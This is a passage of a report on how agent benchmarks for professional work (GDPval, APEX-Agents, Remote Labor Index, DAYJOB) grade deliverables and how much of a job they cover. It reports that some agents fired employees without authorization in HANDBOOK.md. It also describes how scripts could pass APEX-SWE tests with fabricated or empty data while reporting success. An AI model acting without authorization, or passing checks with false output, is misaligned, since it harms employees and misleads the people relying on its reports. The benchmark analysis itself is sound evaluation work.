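Mertens and colleagues estimate that models could reach success rates of 80% to 95% at the minimal standard on most of these tasks by 2029. They consider this a fast scenario, because it assumes progress continues at the pace of the previous two years. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have since risen much faster. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the best agent's odds of success rose about 27-fold, from 1 success per 39 failures to about 7 successes per 10 failures. In the MIT data, the odds for 3- to 4-hour tasks less than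 doubled over five quarters. The comparison isn't exact, because the Remote Labor Index figure follows the best agent and partly reflects better harnesses.

### Separating the task from the grading

It is tempting to compare a rubric score from one benchmark with an acceptance rate from another and blame the rubric for the gap. The results for GPT-5.2 in early 2026 show why this is a mistake:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
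|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Office documents and research | Banking, consulting and law | Design, audio, video and other freelance work |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 2 hours | About 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare it with a professional's work | A model applies a rubric, and every criterion must pass | Evaluators compare it with a freelancer's work |
| GPT-5.2's score | 71% | 23% | 2.5% |

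GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have the most similar grading, because both have people compare the agent's work with a human's. Yet their scores differ the most, by almost 70 points. The gap must therefore come mainly from the tasks and the tools, although the Remote Labor Index also requires that a client would accept the work. An agent that can write a good insurance report may be unable to animate a pair of earbuds, and in the early tests agents often lacked suitable software.

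The rubric-based score falls between the other two, so rubrics don't always give higher scores than people do. The tasks in APEX-Agents take much less time than those in GDPval, but the experts could revise the APEX-Agents tasks until models failed. The agent in APEX-Agents also has to search a large set of files, whereas in GDPval it receives only the relevant files. Either difference could outweigh the effect of the grading.

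Only tests that apply two standards to the same work can isolate the effect of grading. The MIT ratings use three levels of quality, Epoch compares the share of criteria met with its standard for acceptance, and Mahmoud and colleagues had judges compare the same pairs of answers with and without a rubric. In each case, the grading alone made a large difference. Mazeika and colleagues saw signs of the same effect in early trials with rubrics, but they don't report how often a deliverable met the criteria and still failed as a whole.

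### Whether rubric scores overstate ability or predict progress

Low acceptance rates are good evidence that rubric scores overstate what agents can do. Epoch's results support this most directly, since work that earned 65% of the marks was never good enough to use. The score was therefore a very poor estimate of the share of work that AI could take over.

But this objection applies mainly to partial credit. Requiring work to meet every criterion can be as strict as a client's judgement, or stricter. Claude Fable 5 met every criterion on only 3% of AA-Briefcase tasks when the benchmark launched in June 2026. By July, the model's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 15.8%. The two sets of tasks are too different for these figures to be comparable, but the AA-Briefcase result shows that rubric-based scores can be low too. Clients also accept imperfect work. The published practitioners'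 documents that Wang and colleagues graded for FinProBench averaged only 73.7 out of 100.

The opposite view is that rubric scores were an early sign of real progress. In January 2026, when the best agent passed 24.0% of the tasks in APEX-Agents, almost none of the agents' freelance work was acceptable. By September, the best score was 68.6%, though on version 1.1, which changed the tasks and the judge. By November, the best agent's work was acceptable on 41.3% of freelance projects. Anyone who dismissed the rubric scores because of the 2.5% automation rate would have underestimated how soon agents could do some of this work.

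The timing alone doesn't prove that rubrics predicted the rise. New models improved on most tests in 2026, so almost any benchmark would have risen before the acceptance rate did. A better test would be whether models with higher rubric scores later had more work accepted, but the early results don't show whether they did. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.2 was ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, which was ahead of Grok 4. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.2 was again first of the three, with an automation rate of 2.5%, but Grok 4 (2.1%) was ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (1.3%). The gap between the highest and lowest rates is about three projects.

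The Remote Labor Index provides better evidence that finer measures are useful. Besides measuring the automation rate, evaluators compared pairs of agents to see whose deliverable came closer to completing the project. In October 2025, these comparisons showed newer models steadily improving, even though nearly all their work still failed. Partial credit can also show improvement in work that still fails, so it is likely to reveal progress earlier than an acceptance rate near zero.

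The evidence therefore favours using rubric scores to track progress and using client acceptance to judge whether an agent is ready for a job. A rise from 50% to 65% of criteria met probably means that agents have improved, but neither figure measures how much of their work a client would accept.

A benchmark's owner could relate the two measures by asking professionals which deliverables they would accept from a sample that already has rubric scores. Suppose they accept 5% of those that meet 60% to 70% of the criteria, 20% of those that meet 80% to 90%, and 75% of those that meet them all. Readers could then translate a score into an expected acceptance rate for that kind of work. The professionals would also have to explain why they rejected a quarter of the deliverables with full marks, which would show the owner where the rubrics are weak. The owner would need to repeat the comparison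 for new models, especially any trained on similar rubrics, since that training could raise their scores without making clients more willing to accept their work.

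## What the tasks leave out of professional work

An agent could pass all 480 tasks in APEX-Agents, with every verdict correct, without ever asking a client what they meant, defending a valuation in a meeting, or deciding for itself what needed doing that week. Better judges and rubrics can't measure these parts of the job, because no task covers them. To know whether an agent could do someone's job, a reader needs to know how much of the job the tasks represent, as well as how accurate the grading is.

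### How much of a job the tasks can represent

To guide their choice of tasks, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 professionals with an average of 10.8 years' experience. The 58 financial analysts, 77 management consultants and 92 lawyers estimated how they divide their working time:

| | Analysts | Consultants | Lawyers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core activities | 47.2% | 43.5% | 50.0% | 47.4% |
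| Meetings | 14.7% | 18.7% | 10.2% | 14.3% |
| Communications | 13.5% | 14.7% | 12.8% | 13.5% |
| Administration | 10.4% | 10.1% | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| Learning | 8.3% | 7.1% | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| Non-productive time | 6.0% | 5.9% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

The tasks in APEX-Agents come from the core activities, such as financial modelling and legal research. Even tasks that covered all of these activities would represent less than half of a professional's time.

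Some core activities also involve other people, and the agents have nobody to talk to. Consultants spend 10.4% of their core time on customer contact and 8.3% on staff feedback and review. Excluding these activities reduces core work from 43.5% to about 35% of a consultant's total time. Lawyers spend 10.9% of their core time on customer contact, and the rest of their core work takes up about 45% of their total time.

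The tasks match the rest of the core work better in some professions than in others. Legal research accounts for 29% of the law tasks and 25% of lawyers' core time. Analysts spend 13.6% of their core time on research, but only 3 of the 160 banking tasks involve market or sector research, perhaps because agents have no web search. Consultants spend 15.1% of their core time preparing and giving presentations, which very few tasks require.

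These shares are rough because the respondents all came from Mercor's marketplace and estimated their time from memory. Time is also a poor measure of importance. A ten-minute call in which a client admits the family will never sell the company can matter more than a day of modelling.

Other benchmarks have the same limitation. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, by Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compares examples from agent benchmarks with US labor statistics and concludes that current benchmarks give only a narrow measure of agents' ability to do economically valuable work.

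### One prompt and a prepared set of files

Even the work the tasks cover is simpler than it would be in an office. In their review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham note that APEX-Agents, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index all give the agent one fixed prompt and grade one set of outputs. Human projects often involve a long exchange in which the client explains the goal, sees a draft and asks for changes. A fixed prompt leaves out that exchange, and whoever wrote it has already done some of the work. In the Kenvue task, for example, someone had already chosen the price-to-earnings ratio as the right measure and picked the two figures to use.

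Some newer benchmarks test whether a model can identify when it needs to ask a question. *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) introduces SG-LegalClarify, which uses 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law to test whether models can identify ambiguity, including missing facts. DAPLab's *TaxBench*, which was still in development at Columbia University in July 2026, includes requesting missing information as part of preparing a tax return.

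The files are also cleaner than real ones. Benchmark builders remove personal and proprietary information, which can simplify the data. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the files the agent needs, although Brand and Burnham consider this fairly realistic for freelance projects. APEX-Agents adds duplicates, half-finished work and files from other projects. In one task, the agent has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. The task's folders also contain an unrelated client's files and privacy laws from outside the EU. Brand and Burnham think the extra files probably make the tasks more realistic, but can't tell how closely the invented clutter resembles what workers really deal with.

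None of the three benchmarks includes the wider business context, such as a company's policies, processes and strategy. Two other benchmarks include some of it. In CEO Bench, the data company Turing simulates a business that sells sleep products (Weichsel, 2026). The simulation's more than 1,100 files include board materials, payroll records and a year of internal chat. Surge AI, which publishes *DAYJOB*, also publishes HANDBOOK.md, which tests whether agents can follow company handbooks of up to 124 pages. At its release in June 2026, no leading model scored above 25%, and some agents fired employees without authorization. Both benchmarks put the context in documents that an agent can search, but much of what an experienced employee knows about a company isn't written down.

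Leaving out context can also make a task harder, especially for people. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports a Mercor study in which 12 junior accountants did four month-end closes, the routine of finalizing a company's books. All were licensed, and they had about five and a half years' experience on average. They had to find the right numbers in a company's files, do the calculations and produce a table. They scored about 37% on average, and most attempts took between 30 minutes and 3 hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under 10 minutes.

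The accountants had no coworkers to ask and no prior knowledge of the company. The tasks came from a benchmark meant to be hard for models, and overlooking one number could greatly lower a score. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score only 30%. The study is good evidence that Opus 5 is better at searching unfamiliar files and following detailed instructions, but much weaker evidence about who would do better at a company where the accountant had worked for years. Barton also cautions that the tasks didn't measure client communication or asking the right questions, which may matter more as models take over the structured work.

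A poor harness can cause the opposite problem by lowering a model's score on work it could do with better tools. Brand and Burnham suspected this in APEX-Agents, whose harness had 79 tools by their count. Many were wrappers around standard Python software that models probably already use well, and the agent had to choose which tools to load. Brand and Burnham expected a harness built for coding, such as Claude Code, to do better. In the Remote Labor Index, one harness ran on Linux, so agents couldn't use Photoshop and had to use less capable programs.

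Better tools would raise the scores, but the tasks would still leave out meetings and client calls. Brand and Burnham expect that if agents reached very high scores, professionals would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do with coding agents.

### A record of what a benchmark tests

Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose a one-page record that would show readers what a score covers. It has four fields. Their main example is a task from APEX-SWE, Mercor's software engineering benchmark, in which the agent writes a script to upload a list of users to a storage service:

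| Field | What it describes | The upload task |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work that the task stands for | Carrying out a procedure and keeping records |
| Tested setting | The materials, tools and role, and where in the workflow the agent starts | A file of users, login details and a simulated cloud service. The agent starts from a written request and stops before the script goes into real use |
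| Required work product | What the next person or system needs | A working script and an uploaded file whose rows match the list of users |
| Evaluated result | The part of the product that the score checks | Whether the script runs and puts a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place |

The last two fields don't match, because no test compares the uploaded rows with the original list. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, another uploaded only the first user on the list, and the last scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. When the researchers added one check that compared the rows, all three failed and the correct script still passed.

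They then examined the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type, which require agents to connect different software services. The tests for 12 tasks check everything in the deliverable that the source data determines. For 10 tasks they check some of it, and for 3 they check none. In 13 of the 25 tasks, an agent could therefore alter the source data and still pass. One task is to archive customer-support tickets. A script can pass all 14 of its tests without ever contacting the ticket system, by uploading an empty table and reporting that it archived zero tickets.

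Eleven of the 13 tasks with gaps require a collection of records, while 10 of the 12 fully checked tasks require only a single record or value. Checking a whole table takes more work than testing whether one ticket has the right title.

The audit seems reliable about what the tests cover. Two of the researchers classified the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of 25, and a third later matched the final classification on every task. But Hua and colleagues ran altered scripts for only two tasks and judged the rest by reading the test code. They also didn't measure how often agents had passed with wrong data, so the audit doesn't show how much the gaps inflate scores. APEX-SWE is graded by running tests, so we can't apply the figure of 13 in 25 to benchmarks that use a rubric and a judge.

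Hua and colleagues classify missing checks by where the unchecked requirement comes from. If it comes from the task's own materials or from what the benchmark claims to measure, they call the omission an evaluation gap, and the benchmark's owner should add a check or make a narrower claim. If it comes only from how people do such work in practice, they call the omission a scope boundary, which isn't a fault in the benchmark. The score is still valid for what the benchmark claims to measure, but it provides no evidence about anything beyond that.

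One GDPval task has both a scope boundary and an evaluation gap. The agent acts as a federal grant manager and has to create a tool for assessing how risky applicants are. In a real office, someone would have to approve the tool and archive it. These steps aren't part of the task or GDPval's stated scope, so Hua and colleagues classify their absence as a scope boundary. The prompt does require the tool to work for every type of applicant, but the public rubric has no criterion for this, which is an evaluation gap. The experts who compare whole deliverables for GDPval could still notice if a tool didn't work for some types of applicant.

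The Kenvue task is also limited in scope. The prompt calls for only the ratio, but a colleague would probably want to see the share price and the earnings figure before relying on it.

Whether an omission is an evaluation gap or a scope boundary depends on how precisely a benchmark states its claims. GDPval claims to measure realistic, economically valuable work, and a strict reader could argue that realistic work includes getting approval, so leaving it out is a gap. A benchmark's owner could also turn a gap into a scope boundary by claiming to measure less. That would be an improvement if readers noticed the narrower claim, but many see only the leaderboard.

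### Grading what the client didn't ask for

Surge AI's DAYJOB: Tax grades initiative in an attempt to cover some of the missing work. In one task, a client named Anna moved out of her condo in August 2024 and wants to know whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. Under the usual US rules, she can exclude up to $250,000 of her gain from tax if she lived there for at least two of the five years before the sale.

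The five-year period moves with the sale date. Suppose Anna had lived in the condo for many years and moved out at the end of August 2024. She would have about 32 months of residence in the period if she sold at the start of January 2027, but only about 23, one month too few, if she sold at the start of October 2027. Both dates she asked about are therefore safe, but she could lose the exclusion if she sold after the end of August 2027. At a tax rate of 15%, losing it on a gain of $250,000 would cost her $37,500.

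*DAYJOB* reports that OpenAI's Astra didn't mention this deadline in any of its five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus identified it in all five. An agent could have answered Anna's question correctly without mentioning the deadline.

The benchmark's 50 tasks cover eight areas of tax practice, from family returns to corporate transactions. The median task has 30 files, and the largest has 123. Tax experts wrote the tasks, the records and the grading criteria, and each task went through three layers of expert review. Some important issues appear only in the records. For example, a company that services industrial silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but a log shows its crews working in five states, where it may also owe tax.

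An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. In October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with a pass rate of 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. If each model made five attempts at every task, as in the condo case, they passed 27, 24 and 23 of their 250 attempts. These differences are too small to show which of the three is best.

The pass rate also doesn't isolate initiative, because the criteria cover calculations, supporting evidence and the finished deliverable as well. With 20 equally weighted criteria, an agent could miss the deadline and still pass, since 19 out of 20 meets the 95% pass mark. A separate score for the issues that clients didn't raise would be more informative.

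A model that shows initiative on one task can still show poor judgement on another. When a separating couple asked how to divide their retirement accounts, Opus 5.5 told them they weren't legally married, which it had assumed without checking.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues judged unclear prompts by whether an expert could work out what is required. The same test can also help decide whether it is fair to grade an agent on a requirement that isn't in the prompt. The two-out-of-five-year rule is a standard part of US tax law, and Anna's request includes the date she moved out, so a tax adviser would have what they need to find the deadline.

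Hindsight can still make the deadline seem more obvious than it was. An adviser could reasonably leave it out because Anna asked about two dates, both were safe, and the deadline was seven months after the later one. Others might think it more important to warn her about state taxes or her income in each year. A reviewer who has read the rubric can confirm that the deadline is correct, but can't easily judge how many advisers would have thought of it.

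Surge AI could find out whether it's fair to require a mention of the deadline by giving Anna's request to ten tax advisers who hadn't seen the rubric. If nine of them mentioned the deadline, the requirement would be fair, but if only three did, it would make more sense as a bonus.

Rubrics that reward unrequested warnings would also need negative criteria, or agents could earn credit by listing every tax rule that might apply. Surge AI's accounting edition of *DAYJOB*, released in December 2026, tests a related kind of restraint by checking whether agents leave a company's books unchanged when they should.

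It would also help to run each task twice, once with the original prompt and once with an added request to point out any other important tax issues. If Astra found the deadline only with the added request, a user could solve the problem by adding one sentence to the prompt. If it still missed the deadline, the user would need a better model or a human tax adviser.
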